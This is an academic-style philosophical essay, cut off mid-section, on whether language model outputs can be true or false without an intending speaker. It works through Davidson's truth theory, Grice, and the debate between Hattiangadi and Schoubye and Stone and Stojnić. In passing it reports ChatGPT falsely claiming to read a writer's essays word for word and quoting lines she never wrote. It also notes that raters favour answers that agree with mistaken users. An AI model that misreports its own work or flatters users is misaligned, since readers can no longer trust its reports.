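# Whether AI Outputs Are True or False Independently of Developers and Users

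## What it takes for an output to be true or false

People check what large language models write, rely on it and complain when it is wrong, much as they do with what other people tell them. Philosophers of language disagree about whether these habits rest on a mistake. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences have no meaning, because nobody and nothing intends to communicate anything by them. A string without meaning is neither true nor false. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that the sentences have their ordinary English meanings and that many of them are true. Other accounts trace whatever meaning the output has to particular people, such as the people who wrote the training text, the model's developers, the companies that deploy it or its users.

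Some outputs are harder to assess as true or false than others. If a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain and it prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", an example that Stone and Stojnić use, the output looks plainly true. Another chatbot might print "A bat is stuck in the window", a sentence that Hattiangadi and Schoubye chose because English has two unrelated words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. That sentence may be true on one reading and false on the other. If a bank's software prints "high risk" beside a loan applicant's name, the output is not a sentence, and nobody could check it without first knowing which risk is meant, over what period and by what standard.

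### The things that are true or false

Philosophers call anything that is true or false a truth-bearer, and they have proposed several candidates. One is the sentence, which can mean either a sentence type or a sentence token. A type is a repeatable pattern of words, and a token is one written or spoken instance of it. If a thousand users ask the same chatbot for the capital of Spain, they may receive a thousand tokens of a single type.

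Types make poor truth-bearers. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth*, Jack likes chocolate and Jill does not, so "I like chocolate" is true when Jack says it and false when Jill does. If the type had a truth value, it would be both true and false. Tokens avoid this contradiction, but there are too few of them. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and there is presumably a truth about each, but people will never write a sentence for every one.

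Many philosophers therefore prefer propositions. A proposition is what a meaningful declarative sentence expresses on an occasion, and different sentences can express the same one. For example, an English speaker and a Norwegian speaker can both state that Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on propositions defines them as the primary bearers of truth and falsity and as things that several people can believe at once. This rules out tokens, since a token belongs to a single occasion. Not everyone accepts such abstract objects. Donald Davidson (1917–2003) held that nothing is true or false without creatures who use sentences. He did without propositions and tied the truth conditions of sentences to how speakers use them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains.

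Even if propositions are what is true or false, something must still make a particular output express one proposition rather than another, or none at all. The proposition that Madrid is the capital of Spain would be true if nobody had ever built a chatbot, but that is a fact about Spain, and it doesn't explain why an output expresses that proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an example from astronomy. The order of the planets doesn't depend on human convention, but if English speakers had given the name "Saturn" to a different planet, "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun" would have expressed something false.

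A little notation keeps the two matters apart. Let *o* be an output, *c* the occasion on which a machine prints it, and C(*o*, *c*) the proposition it then expresses, if there is one. Treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, that is, of complete ways things could be, and let @ stand for the actual world. Then:

*o* is true on occasion *c* if and only if there is a proposition C(*o*, *c*) and @ ∈ C(*o*, *c*).

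The condition on @ is close to trivial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) observes of a similar formula. Once an output has a truth condition, the world settles whether the output meets it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the mapping from output to proposition as a separate step that must come before anyone can assess a truth value. Almost all the disagreement about chatbots concerns that mapping. Developers may strongly influence which proposition, if any, C picks out, but they have no more power than anyone else over whether @ belongs to a given proposition.

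With the bat, C has two candidate values. Suppose that a cricket bat is jammed in the window frame and no animal is stuck there. Then @ belongs to the proposition about sports equipment but not to the one about mammals, and the output has a definite truth value only if something determines which proposition it expresses. (If both kinds of bat are stuck, the output is true on either reading, but which proposition it expresses is still unsettled.) A sentence can also be ambiguous when none of its words is. *Truth and Meaning*, a handbook chapter on the subject, gives the example "Everyone loves someone", which can mean either that there is one person whom everyone loves or that each person loves someone, possibly a different person in each case.

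Switching to a different theory of truth would not make a meaningless string true or false. Some philosophers think truth is correspondence to facts, others think it is coherence among beliefs, and there are other views. But the usual candidates for truth-bearers are all meaningful things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

### Truth-apt, true, meaningful, asserted, believed

An output is truth-apt if it can be true or false, whether or not anyone knows which. People easily confuse truth-aptness with other properties, and several arguments about chatbots fail because of this confusion.

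An output can be truth-apt without being true. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine a simple program that takes a sentence a person has written about Shakespeare, swaps in another name and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". They count the result as meaningful but false, and it must be truth-apt to be false. Ordinary complaints about chatbots rest on the same assumption. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It printed "I am actually reading them—every word", along with quotations she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that anyone who faults such output as a fabrication has already treated it as something that could have been accurate. But the critics could be wrong to treat it that way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say instead that readers pretend a competent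 speaker wrote the words, and that what this pretended speaker states is false.

A sentence can be meaningful without being true or false, as with "Who won the World Series in 1951?" and "Please close the window". Chatbots produce many such questions and instructions. Some declarative sentences are also doubtful cases. ChatGPT called one of Guinzburg's essays "a stunning piece", and some philosophers hold that evaluations of this kind express the speaker's attitude rather than a proposition. If they are right, the remark has no truth value, whether a person or a chatbot makes it.

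To assert something is to put it forward as true and become answerable for it. A sentence can be true or false without anyone asserting it. Someone who says "If a bat is stuck in the window, call the caretaker" does not assert that a bat is stuck there, though the clause after "if" can be true or false just as it could on its own. So we can ask whether the sentence about Madrid is true without settling who, if anyone, asserts it. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open who asserts it. They defend a claim about the words and set aside whether the chatbot itself means anything by printing them.

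None of these requires the speaker to believe what he says. Suppose a man wants a visitor to miss her train and tells her that it has already left. He believes that it is still at the platform, but it left five minutes ago. His assertion is true, although he does not believe it. A sentence can therefore be truth-apt without its producer believing it. Davidson makes a broader claim, that there could be no truth or falsehood in a world without any believers. The liar is no counterexample to that claim, since he has plenty of other beliefs.

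### Sentence meaning, speaker meaning and derived content

The man at the station chose his words, but people sometimes produce words they did not choose. What the words mean in the language (sentence meaning) then differs from what the person means by them (speaker meaning). Stone and Stojnić describe a speaker who wants to say that cats belong to the family *Felidae* but says "rats" by mistake. Her sentence is false, and in a quiz she would lose the point, even if everybody could tell what she had in mind. They take such slips to show that words can carry a content their speaker never intended. The case supports that claim, but it does not show that words can have content without a speaker who has intentions, because the woman did intend to say something, and to say it in English.

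Another distinction concerns where content comes from. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland 1987) introduces aboutness with the remark that a belief can be about icebergs, whereas an iceberg is not about anything. Books and films can also be about things, but on the common view only because of people. A thing's content is derived if the thing has it only because of the minds that made it or use it, and original otherwise. Human thoughts are the usual example of original content. Not all philosophers accept the contrast. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) defends original content for thoughts against Daniel Dennett, who appears to have argued that people have only derived content.

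Something with only derived content can still be true or false. A road sign that reads "Madrid 40 km" has its content only because of road engineers and drivers, and it is false if somebody puts it up in the wrong place. Similarly, people designed the system that produces a bank's form letters so that its sentences would match the customer records. Stone and Stojnić report that philosophers have seen little mystery in this, apart from small puzzles such as how "you" can refer to a customer whom the designers never met. A chatbot's output could therefore be true or false even if its content were only derived. It is harder to identify the people from whom that content derives, because developers do not design a chatbot's sentences as they design a form letter.

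Lederman and Mahowald make a similar distinction but divide the cases slightly differently. They call the meaning of an author's own inscription basic and the meaning of a printed copy derivative, and they stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. An author's handwritten sentence therefore has basic meaning in their terms, even though its content is derived in the older sense because it comes from the author's thoughts.

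### How a language model produces text

Developers begin with a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and cut it into short strings of characters, many of them shorter than words. Engineers call these strings "tokens", but this report uses that word in a different sense and calls them "pieces". The model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. In training, it receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. An automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the piece that does come next and adjusts the values to reduce the error. Further training changes which answers the model tends to produce. People rate alternative answers, and developers fit a second program, called a reward model, to predict such ratings. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model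 scores highly. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that match a solution key or pass an automatic test.

When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next piece of text. The software selects a piece, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. This process produces the sentence about Madrid without anyone deciding to tell this user that Madrid is the capital of Spain. But the probabilities depend on what a great many people wrote about Madrid and on which answers other people preferred or confirmed. Ratings are an imperfect guide to truth because, as Stone and Stojnić note, raters often prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user.

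### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean at least four things when someone asks whether outputs are true or false independently of developers and users.

Independence can mean independence of intention, where an output has its content even though nobody intends to communicate that content when the output is printed. Stone and Stojnić claim that chatbot outputs are independent in this sense, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny it.

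Independence can mean independence of purpose, so that an output's content would be the same whatever the builders and deployers wanted the system for. The sentence about Madrid seems independent in this way, because it would still be about Madrid even if a shop had installed the chatbot to sell shoes. The label "high risk" is a much weaker candidate, because English does not fix which risk it concerns, and the bank's purpose is an obvious place to look for the answer.

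Independence can also mean independence from readers. Companies store a great deal of machine-generated text that nobody will ever read. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two cases. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, a logic student named Luke sends those words in a text message. The ants' pattern has only the meaning a passer-by gives it. Luke's message has a definite meaning whether or not anyone interprets it, and it is false, because Gödel proved the theorem. If a chatbot's output is like Luke's message, it can be true or false even if nobody reads it. If it is like the ants' pattern, it is neither until someone reads it, and perhaps not even then.

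Finally, independence can mean that an output would be true or false even if there were no language users at all. The difference between propositions and tokens matters most here. If only tokens or beliefs could be true, then nothing would be true in a world without minds, "not even the truth that there were no conscious creatures", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this consequence unacceptably paradoxical. Those who believe in propositions can avoid it, because the proposition that Saturn is the sixth planet could be true with nobody there to say so. But the truth of that proposition wouldn't give an output meaning. In a world that had never contained a language, marks in the shape of "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun" would mean no more than the ants' trail. An output could be independent of language users in this sense only if its shape alone gave it a meaning,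 and the example of the renamed planet counts against that.

Independence of all language users is by far the strongest of these claims. An output that needed no language users would need no intending speaker and no reader either. The reverse does not follow, as a case from Lederman and Mahowald shows. A page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and drifts into a faulty photocopier, which produces a copy that nobody meant to make. The name on the copy still refers to the poet, and the copied sentences still mean what the biographer's sentences meant. Yet no one intended to communicate anything by the copy, the photocopier's makers had no purpose that bears on Shakespeare, and the copy may never be read. If neither the biographer nor anyone else had ever used English, however, the sheet would carry only ink marks. So one can consistently hold that an output needs no intention on the occasion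 it is produced and that it would mean nothing if there had never been any language users.

Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's output can be meaningful without any intention from the chatbot, but they do require words whose causal history leads back to the people who introduced them and conventions that a human community maintains. They compare the chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program does not intentionally follow the rules. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also argues that output is meaningful because it depends on a linguistic system that already existed. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy has meaning without any intention in the photocopier, because the machine preserves what an author meant. But they deny that a language model preserves anyone's meaning when it produces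 sentences that no author wrote.

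## Davidson's argument that truth needs believers

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Stone and Stojnić, and Grindrod disagree about where a sentence gets its meaning, whereas Davidson asked what truth itself requires. The first chapter of his *Truth and Predication*, published posthumously in 2005, begins with the claim that no object or event in the world "would be true or false if there were not thinking creatures". Clough's (2006) review of the book traces the chapter to lectures that Davidson gave in 1989 and published in 1990 as "The Structure and Content of Truth". Davidson credited the American pragmatist John Dewey with concluding from the chapter's opening claim that philosophers have no privileged access to truth and that truth has essential connections with human interests. He agreed that these connections exist but thought Dewey had misdescribed them.

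Davidson argued that truth needs believers, but he rejected the view that people decide what is true, along with every theory that defines truth by what people can justify. He objected that under such a theory, a sentence's truth value could change merely because people's means of justifying it had changed.

Davidson did not set out his argument in numbered steps. This version stays close to his texts:

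- Bearers: whatever is true or false is either a sentence as somebody uses it (an utterance or an inscription) or a belief.
- Use: sounds and marks count as sentences only if creatures use sentences.
- Interpretation: use gives a sentence a truth condition only where an interpreter could work out what the speakers hold true.
- Conclusion: without thinking creatures, nothing would be true or false.

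A world with no thinking creatures contains no beliefs, since every belief is somebody's. Nobody there uses sentences or holds any sentence true, because holding a sentence true means believing something about it. Any marks in that world therefore have no truth conditions, and by the bearers premise, nothing else there could be true or false.

The argument depends mostly on the interpretation premise. Davidson (1996) expressed the thought behind it in *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*, writing that people care about truth because there are utterances, inscriptions and states of belief to apply it to. As far as he could see, the concept would have no content without evidence connecting it to such things.

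### A truth theory for three words

The premise comes from a theory of meaning that Davidson proposed in his 1967 paper *Truth and Meaning* (the handbook chapter quoted earlier has the same title). He took its formal method from the logician Alfred Tarski, who required that a definition of truth for a language entail a "T-sentence" for every sentence of that language. The stock example is "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." Glanzberg explains in *The Concept of Truth* that one could list the T-sentences of a finite language, but a language with infinitely many sentences needs rules that generate them from the parts of sentences.

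Suppose that a stranger shares a house with a dog, Bruno, and a cat, Minka, and speaks a language nobody else in the neighbourhood knows. The stranger has two names, "Bo" and "Ki", and one predicate, "lum". Let *s* be a speaker and *t* a time. A truth theory for this language needs only four rules:

1. "Bo" refers, for *s* at *t*, to Bruno.
2. "Ki" refers, for *s* at *t*, to Minka.
3. A thing *x* satisfies "lum", for *s* at *t*, if and only if *x* is asleep at *t*.
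4. A name followed by a predicate is true, for *s* at *t*, if and only if the thing the name refers to satisfies the predicate, for *s* at *t*.

By rule 4, "Bo lum" is true for *s* at *t* if and only if what "Bo" refers to satisfies "lum". By rule 1, that thing is Bruno. Rule 3 then gives the T-sentence:

"Bo lum" is true for *s* at *t* if and only if Bruno is asleep at *t*.

The theory mentions a time because Bruno wakes up. It mentions a speaker because somebody else might use the same sounds for something different.

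So far this is only a piece of logic. Swapping Bruno and Minka in rules 1 and 2 gives an equally consistent theory, on which "Bo lum" is true if and only if the cat is asleep. Davidson compared such theories to the axioms of a theory of measurement, which endless unintended patterns of objects can satisfy until someone specifies how to apply them to, for example, temperature. Tarski went further and turned his rules into an explicit definition of truth for a particular language. Davidson instead left "true" undefined, as a word readers already understand, so that one can ask whether the rules fit what a given speaker does.

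For the stranger, the evidence might look like this:

| Occasion | Bruno | Minka | Stranger's response to "Bo lum" | Stranger's response to "Ki lum" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | asleep | awake | assents | dissents |
| Noon | awake | asleep | dissents | assents |
| Night | asleep | asleep | assents | assents |

The original theory fits all six responses. The theory with the names swapped fails in the morning. A theory on which "lum" means "is the only one asleep" fits the responses until night, then fails too. These responses connect the rules to the stranger, and they are evidence about what the stranger holds true.

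This evidence doesn't settle what each word refers to. Suppose "Bo" refers to Minka, "Ki" refers to Bruno, and "lum" is true of a thing if and only if its housemate is asleep. Since Minka's housemate is Bruno, "Bo lum" is then true if and only if Bruno is asleep. This theory makes the right prediction every time. Davidson accepted that evidence of this kind may fix the truth conditions of whole sentences while leaving the reference of single words open.

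Davidson worried more about a different loophole. Rule 3 could be changed so that *x* satisfies "lum" if and only if *x* is asleep and every dog is a dog. Every T-sentence would still be correct, even though "Bo lum" is surely not about every dog. Davidson answered by looking at what causes the stranger to assent, which is the sleeping dog and not the logical truism.

### Radical interpretation and charity

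The table makes the interpreter's job look easier than it is. Suppose the stranger assents to "Bo lum" while Bruno lies awake with his eyes shut. "Lum" may mean "is lying still", or it may mean "is asleep" and the stranger is mistaken. An assent depends on both what the sentence means to the speaker and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither at the start. Davidson called the task of working out both together radical interpretation.

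Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely consistent, and largely right about what he is well placed to observe. This rules out some theories without making the speaker infallible. If the stranger assents to "Bo lum" on forty occasions when Bruno is asleep and once when Bruno is only pretending to be, charity favours using "is asleep" in the translation and attributing one error to the stranger. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas likewise allow, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, that an interpreter may attribute a few false beliefs and limited contradictions to a speaker whose beliefs are mostly true and coherent.

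*Truth & Predication* (Speaks 2006), another review of the book, describes how Davidson extended this from sentences about sleeping pets to an entire language. The interpreter begins by pairing each observation sentence with the circumstances that lead the speaker to assent to it. Assuming that the speaker is consistent then helps the interpreter identify the words for "not", "and" and the like, because a speaker will seldom assent to both a sentence and its negation. For sentences further from observation, the interpreter finds out which ones the speaker would rather have true. The interpreter then uses a version of decision theory to turn these preferences into two numbers for each sentence, one for how probable the speaker thinks it is and one for how much he would like it to be true. Combined with the truth conditions of the observation sentences, these numbers are supposed to yield truth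 conditions for all the rest. Speaks calls the assumption that they do "an enormous 'if'".

Davidson modelled this on the work of Frank Ramsey, who had asked how anyone could measure a person's degree of belief when neither the person nor an onlooker can observe it. Ramsey laid down conditions for rational preference and in effect proved that, if a person's preferences meet them, one can work out from those preferences how strongly he believes things and how much he wants them. Ramsey assumed only that people come close enough to being perfectly rational. Davidson likewise thought of a truth theory for a speaker as a structure that one finds in behaviour "with an allowable degree of fitting and fudging".

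Davidson also held that people interpret their neighbours in this way, not only strangers. The New York Review of Books gives the example of an old friend who remarks that the sea is calm. Her meaning seems obvious because she speaks English, but a listener who knows that they share a language has already interpreted her.

All this explains how an interpreter might discover truth conditions. The interpretation premise also requires that a sentence have no truth condition unless an interpreter could discover it in this way. To establish this, Davidson claimed that the conditions that typically cause people to hold a sentence true "constitute the truth conditions, and hence the meanings". On this view, holding true helps determine meaning as well as being evidence of it. Clough quotes a related claim from the book, that "public availability is a constitutive aspect of language".

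Philosophers who think that words get their meaning from inner representations that might stay hidden from every observer will reject both claims. Others accept that an interpreter must share the speaker's concepts but doubt that the two must agree about much else. Davidson replied that one cannot separate having the concept of a dog from the way one applies it to particular dogs. He later wrote that he had no proof in advance that an interpreter who started from nothing would succeed, but he thought success plausible because charity governs all understanding anyway. The premise is therefore a substantial theory of meaning, and people who use it against chatbots commit themselves to all of it.

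### Three readings for model output

Davidson does not mention machines in this argument; he discussed them separately in an essay on Turing's test. To apply the argument to a chatbot's output, one has to decide how closely the believers must be connected to the words, and there are at least three possibilities.

- The existence reading: some believers must exist.
- The type reading: believers must use sentences of this type.
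- The token reading: this very token must have a link to a believer's utterance.

In his opening sentence, Davidson asserts only the existence reading, that there would be no truth without believers. Chatbot outputs meet that condition, since the world has billions of believers. It doesn't follow that each true sentence needs a believer of its own. Similarly, there would be no money if nobody accepted any, but a newly minted coin is money before anyone has paid with it. Someone who infers from Davidson's conclusion that an output isn't true because the chatbot believes nothing has added a premise that the conclusion doesn't supply.

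But the existence of believers isn't enough to make marks true or false. If everyone spoke only English, the marks "Bo lum" would be neither, however many believers there were. Though the use premise isn't worded this way, it therefore points to the type reading, on which a string counts as a sentence only if it belongs to some language that creatures use.

The type reading needs a small change, because chatbots print many sentences that nobody has used. Suppose the stranger has a second predicate, "dor", for eating. An interpreter who has heard "Bo lum", "Bo dor" and "Ki dor" can work out when "Ki lum" would be true without having heard it. So the believers need to use the words and the ways of combining them, but they need not have used the whole sentence. With that change, the type reading is a modest extension of Davidson. The interpretation premise supports it too, since what people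 hold true gives the words and combinations their contribution to truth conditions.

There is less reason to attribute the token reading to Davidson. It would follow if the bearers premise meant that somebody must have uttered or written every true or false token. But Davidson lists inscriptions among the things that can be true and doesn't say that each one needs its own believer, and a truth theory covers sentences that the speaker never produces.

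Its best support comes from the letter *s* in the T-sentence. On Davidson's account a sentence is true for a speaker at a time, and a chatbot's output may have no speaker to put in that place. How much this matters varies with the output. Take two T-sentences for English:

"Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true for *s* at *t* if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain at *t*.

"I am reading" is true for *s* at *t* if and only if *s* is reading at *t*.

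In the sentence about Madrid, the speaker *s* doesn't appear after "if and only if". The result at a given time is the same for every English speaker, so one could drop the speaker and say "true in English at *t*". But "I am reading" is partly about the speaker, so nobody can assess it until *s* has a value. The same applies to ChatGPT's claim to Guinzburg that it was reading her essays. The example of the bat in the window raises a similar difficulty, because a truth theory for English needs a separate rule for each word spelled "bat", and the speaker normally determines which rule applies. The token reading is therefore more persuasive for outputs with "I", "that" or an ambiguous word than for the sentence about Madrid.

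Someone could still insist on it for every output by arguing that marks belong to English only if an English speaker made them. *A Davidsonian version of Dissemination and Abandonment*, an essay on Davidson and the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, comes close to this. It assumes that a rational agent's intention lies behind every meaningful utterance or inscription. It also distinguishes copies, which descend from an original, from duplicates, which merely match it, as when two people happen to say "It is five o'clock" at the same moment.

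A chatbot's sentence about Madrid matches many human sentences, but unless the model has reproduced a particular passage, it is hard to say which one the chatbot is copying. If meaning passed only from original to copy, most chatbot output would be meaningless. This reasoning extends Davidson's view and relies on an assumption about intention that the argument from believers does not support.

### Truths with nobody there to state them

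Any flaw in the argument itself also affects all three readings. The most familiar objection is that there were oceans long before any creature could think, and surely it was true then that there were oceans. Davidson can agree that there were oceans then. When someone says today "There were oceans before there were thinkers", the T-sentence for her utterance mentions oceans and thinkers but doesn't require that anyone was there to observe the oceans. On his view, though, nothing existed at the time for "true" to apply to.

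The same reply helps with the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's paradox about a world without minds. A map of an uninhabited island can be accurate without being on the island. Likewise, people in our world can truly describe a world without minds, even though nobody in that world uses sentences.

Opponents may answer that "there are no minds" entails "it is true that there are no minds", so something would be true in a world without minds. Davidson could resist this with his analysis of "Galileo said that the earth moves". He treated it as two sentences, with "that" in the first referring to the speaker's own utterance of the second. If "it is true that" works the same way, the truth belongs to an utterance made in our world about the world without minds. This reply is consistent, but it depends on an analysis of "that" which many philosophers of language reject.

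Sentences that nobody utters are less of a problem. Once the stranger's use of the words has fixed rules for them, the theory specifies when "Ki lum" would be true for him now, whether or not he says it. The same reasoning covers the order of a shuffled pack of cards, since a few dozen words and some grammar can describe every possible order.

Facts about things without names look harder to account for. A language with a finite vocabulary has only as many finite sentences as there are whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers will never have a name or description of their own. Tarski's notion of satisfaction helps here, because a nameless number can satisfy "is greater than zero" just as Bruno satisfies "lum", and "Some number is greater than zero" can be true because of it. There is still no separate true sentence for each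 nameless number, so people who want a separate truth for each will want propositions.

### Propositions and trivial truth

Speaks thinks the obvious alternative is that sentences, assertions and beliefs are true because they express true propositions, and finds it puzzling that Davidson barely discusses it. A proposition has its truth condition essentially, so no speaker's habits could have given it one. If that is right, the bearers premise is false.

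Hans-Johann Glock raised a related objection to Davidson's opening claim in "Truth Without People?" (1997). Saying and believing require people, but what is true or false is what someone says or believes, or could say or believe, and that can be true when nobody is there to say it. On this view, Davidson draws a conclusion about what people state from a fact about their acts of speech.

Davidson's answer, as Speaks reconstructs it, is in the later chapters on what makes some strings of words, but not others, true or false. If "Theaetetus" in Plato's example "Theaetetus sits" stands for a man and "sits" stands for the property of sitting, the sentence merely names two things, as a list does. Adding the relation between the man and the property only makes the list longer, as does adding a further relation. Davidson concluded that naming entities will never explain how a sentence can be true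 or false. He preferred to start with the condition under which "sits" is true of someone and build up from there, as rule 3 does for "lum". If every account of propositions runs into the list problem, propositions cannot explain the truth of sentences.

Speaks finds this only partly convincing. The argument shows that properties can't be the whole explanation, but Davidson treats it as showing that they can't be any part of the explanation. An explanation could combine properties with the grammar of the sentence.

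The objection from propositions is probably strong enough to block the general conclusion that nothing would be true without thinkers. However, someone who believes in propositions could still accept Davidson's opening sentence as he worded it, because it is about objects and events in the world. An utterance is an event and a printed line is an object, but a proposition is not obviously either. The objection also doesn't affect the use premise or the interpretation premise, which can still help explain why an output expresses a particular proposition. The type reading may therefore be right even if the bearers premise is false.

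Deflationists also object, holding that truth is too thin a notion to have essential connections with anything. W. V. Quine wrote that to call "Brutus killed Caesar" true is in effect just to say that Brutus killed Caesar. Davidson answered that this works only for a sentence in a language one already understands. Tarski could define truth for one language at a time and proved, under plausible assumptions, that no definition covers them all. His definitions therefore don't specify what truth in English has in common with truth in the stranger's language. Davidson thought the common element was the way each definition fits what some speakers do.

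The philosopher Paul Horwich tried to avoid this by applying truth to propositions. He held that the uncontroversial instances of "the proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*" exhaust the concept of truth. Davidson said he could not understand these instances. In "the proposition that Socrates is wise is true if and only if Socrates is wise", the words "Socrates is wise" occur once inside a name for a proposition and once as an ordinary sentence, and he saw no way to explain how they could have the same meaning in both places. He also denied that anyone could explain meaning without using the concept of truth. Horwich says that understanding a sentence means knowing when it is proper to assert it. Davidson replied that a person is justified in asserting a sentence, in the relevant sense, only if he believes it is true.

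That dispute remains open, but it matters less for chatbots than it first appears. A deflationist can call the output about Madrid true by saying that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but this treats the output as a sentence of his own language. Whether a machine's marks belong to his language is the question at issue, and Horwich, who rejects Davidson's account of meaning, would still answer it by appealing to how people use the words.

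### Speakers who break the rules

Davidson's own "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986) threatens the type reading because it denies that shared conventions fix what a speaker means. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Richard Brinsley Sheridan play, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her listeners understand her because they begin with expectations about her words, which Davidson called a prior theory, and revise them into a "passing theory" as she speaks. Communication succeeds when speaker and listener share the passing theory, which may fit only one speaker for one remark. Davidson concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language means a body of rules that people learn in advance and then apply.

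If Davidson was right, the common use of "epitaph" for words about the dead doesn't settle what Mrs Malaprop's sentence means, and so doesn't settle whether it is true. One believer is enough to give the word a meaning on this occasion, against everyone else's usage. The type reading survives in a weak form, because one believer, Mrs Malaprop, does use the words in that sense. But a chatbot's defenders need other people's usage to supply a truth condition for words that none of those people produced, and Davidson's late view gives them no rule by which it would.

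In *Davidson Review*, Bennett accepts the point about repairs but resists the general conclusion. He relies on David Lewis's account of convention, in which people follow a regularity because they expect one another to follow it, and this is open to everyone involved. Repairing a slip is different because the listener often notices something the speaker has missed. Bennett imagines creatures, the Condescenders, whose communication is never open in this way, but he doesn't think human languages work like theirs. He argues that Lewis's account fits much of what people do with words and helps explain even the exchanges it doesn't fit.

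Bennett seems right about ordinary cases. Listeners could hardly tell that Mrs Malaprop had misused "epitaph" unless most people used it in a settled way, and they need some basis for what Davidson calls their prior theories. But this shows only that common usage is good evidence of what speakers mean. The stronger type reading holds only if common usage gives words a meaning even when no speaker means anything by them.

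Suppose a chatbot prints "The poem contains three epitaphs" about a poem with three epithets and no epitaphs. If Mrs Malaprop said this, it would be true on Davidson's account, because she would have meant epithets. If convention fixes the meaning of the chatbot's sentence, the sentence is false. If only a speaker can fix its meaning and the chatbot is not a speaker, the sentence is neither true nor false.

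## The argument that outputs mean nothing without intentions

The view that only a speaker can give words a meaning owes much to Paul Grice (1913–1988), whose 1957 paper "Meaning" analysed what it is for a person to mean something by an utterance. In a simplified version, a speaker means that *p* by an utterance if and only if she intends all of the following:

1. Her audience will come to believe that *p*.
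2. The audience will recognise that she intends this.
3. The audience will believe that *p* partly because of that recognition.

Suppose a host wants her guest to realise that it is past midnight. If she quietly turns a clock towards him and hopes he won't notice, she meets only condition 1. If she turns the clock openly, he can see what she wants him to believe, but he believes it because of the clock. If there is no clock and she says "It's past midnight", he has only her word for it, and he believes it partly because he sees that she wants him to. On Grice's account, she means that it is past midnight only in this last case.

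This is an account of speaker meaning. As Stone and Stojnić explain, Grice also hoped to derive the meanings of words from what speakers mean by them, and later philosophers used intentions to identify the words themselves. In "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", "racket" could be the English word for a noise or the one for a piece of sports equipment, and David Kaplan holds that the speaker's intention determines which word she has uttered. Saul Kripke similarly argued that a name keeps its reference as it passes from one person to the next only if each intends to use it as the previous person did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain. Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer add that an intention to refer to a particular thing is itself a communicative intention of Grice's kind. If all of them are right, a machine without communicative intentions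 doesn't produce words, so it can't produce true statements either.

### Putnam's ant

The example of the ants that seemed to write about Peano is based on an earlier one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In his 1981 chapter *Brains in a vat*, an ant crawls across sand and by chance traces a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam expected most people to deny that the ant had drawn Churchill, since it had never seen him or a picture of him and had no intention of depicting him.

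Hattiangadi and Schoubye change the example so that the trail resembles the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita, the speaker in most of their examples, comes across it and naturally reads it as English, but when pressed, she agrees that a trail with that origin has no meaning of its own.

The ant lacks both an intention and any contact with Churchill or with English, so it is less clear why its trail has no meaning. Putnam was interested in the missing contact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets out his "causal constraint", on which a term refers to an object only if the two have an appropriate causal connection. A language model may also lack intentions, but it isn't cut off from English as the ant is, because training on people's writing has set its internal values. A photocopy can help show which lack matters, because it has the causal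 connection without the intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, so the ant alone doesn't show that meaning requires an intention.

### The two premises

Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore rely on a separate argument, which has two premises:

- Need: an expression has a literal meaning on an occasion only if there are suitable intentions, and related attitudes such as beliefs about what words mean, behind it.
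- Lack: language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
- Conclusion: the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

In the notation introduced earlier, they conclude that C(*o*, *c*) does not exist for any output *o* of a language model. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would then be neither true nor false when a chatbot prints it, whatever developers and users think of it.

The need premise leaves open whose intentions must be behind an expression. It has to, in order to allow for photocopies, which get their meaning from an author's intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion therefore requires that nobody's intentions can give a chatbot's outputs meaning in the way an author's intentions give a photocopy meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies this, arguing that the intentions with which people designed the system can give its outputs meaning and a truth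 value.

### What Sita's sentences show

The first evidence for the need premise comes from ambiguity. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she usually has either the mammal or the sports equipment in mind, and it seems natural that this settles what she has said. Grammar can also make a sentence ambiguous. "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" can mean that Frank used the briefcase to hit the boy or that the boy he hit had the briefcase.

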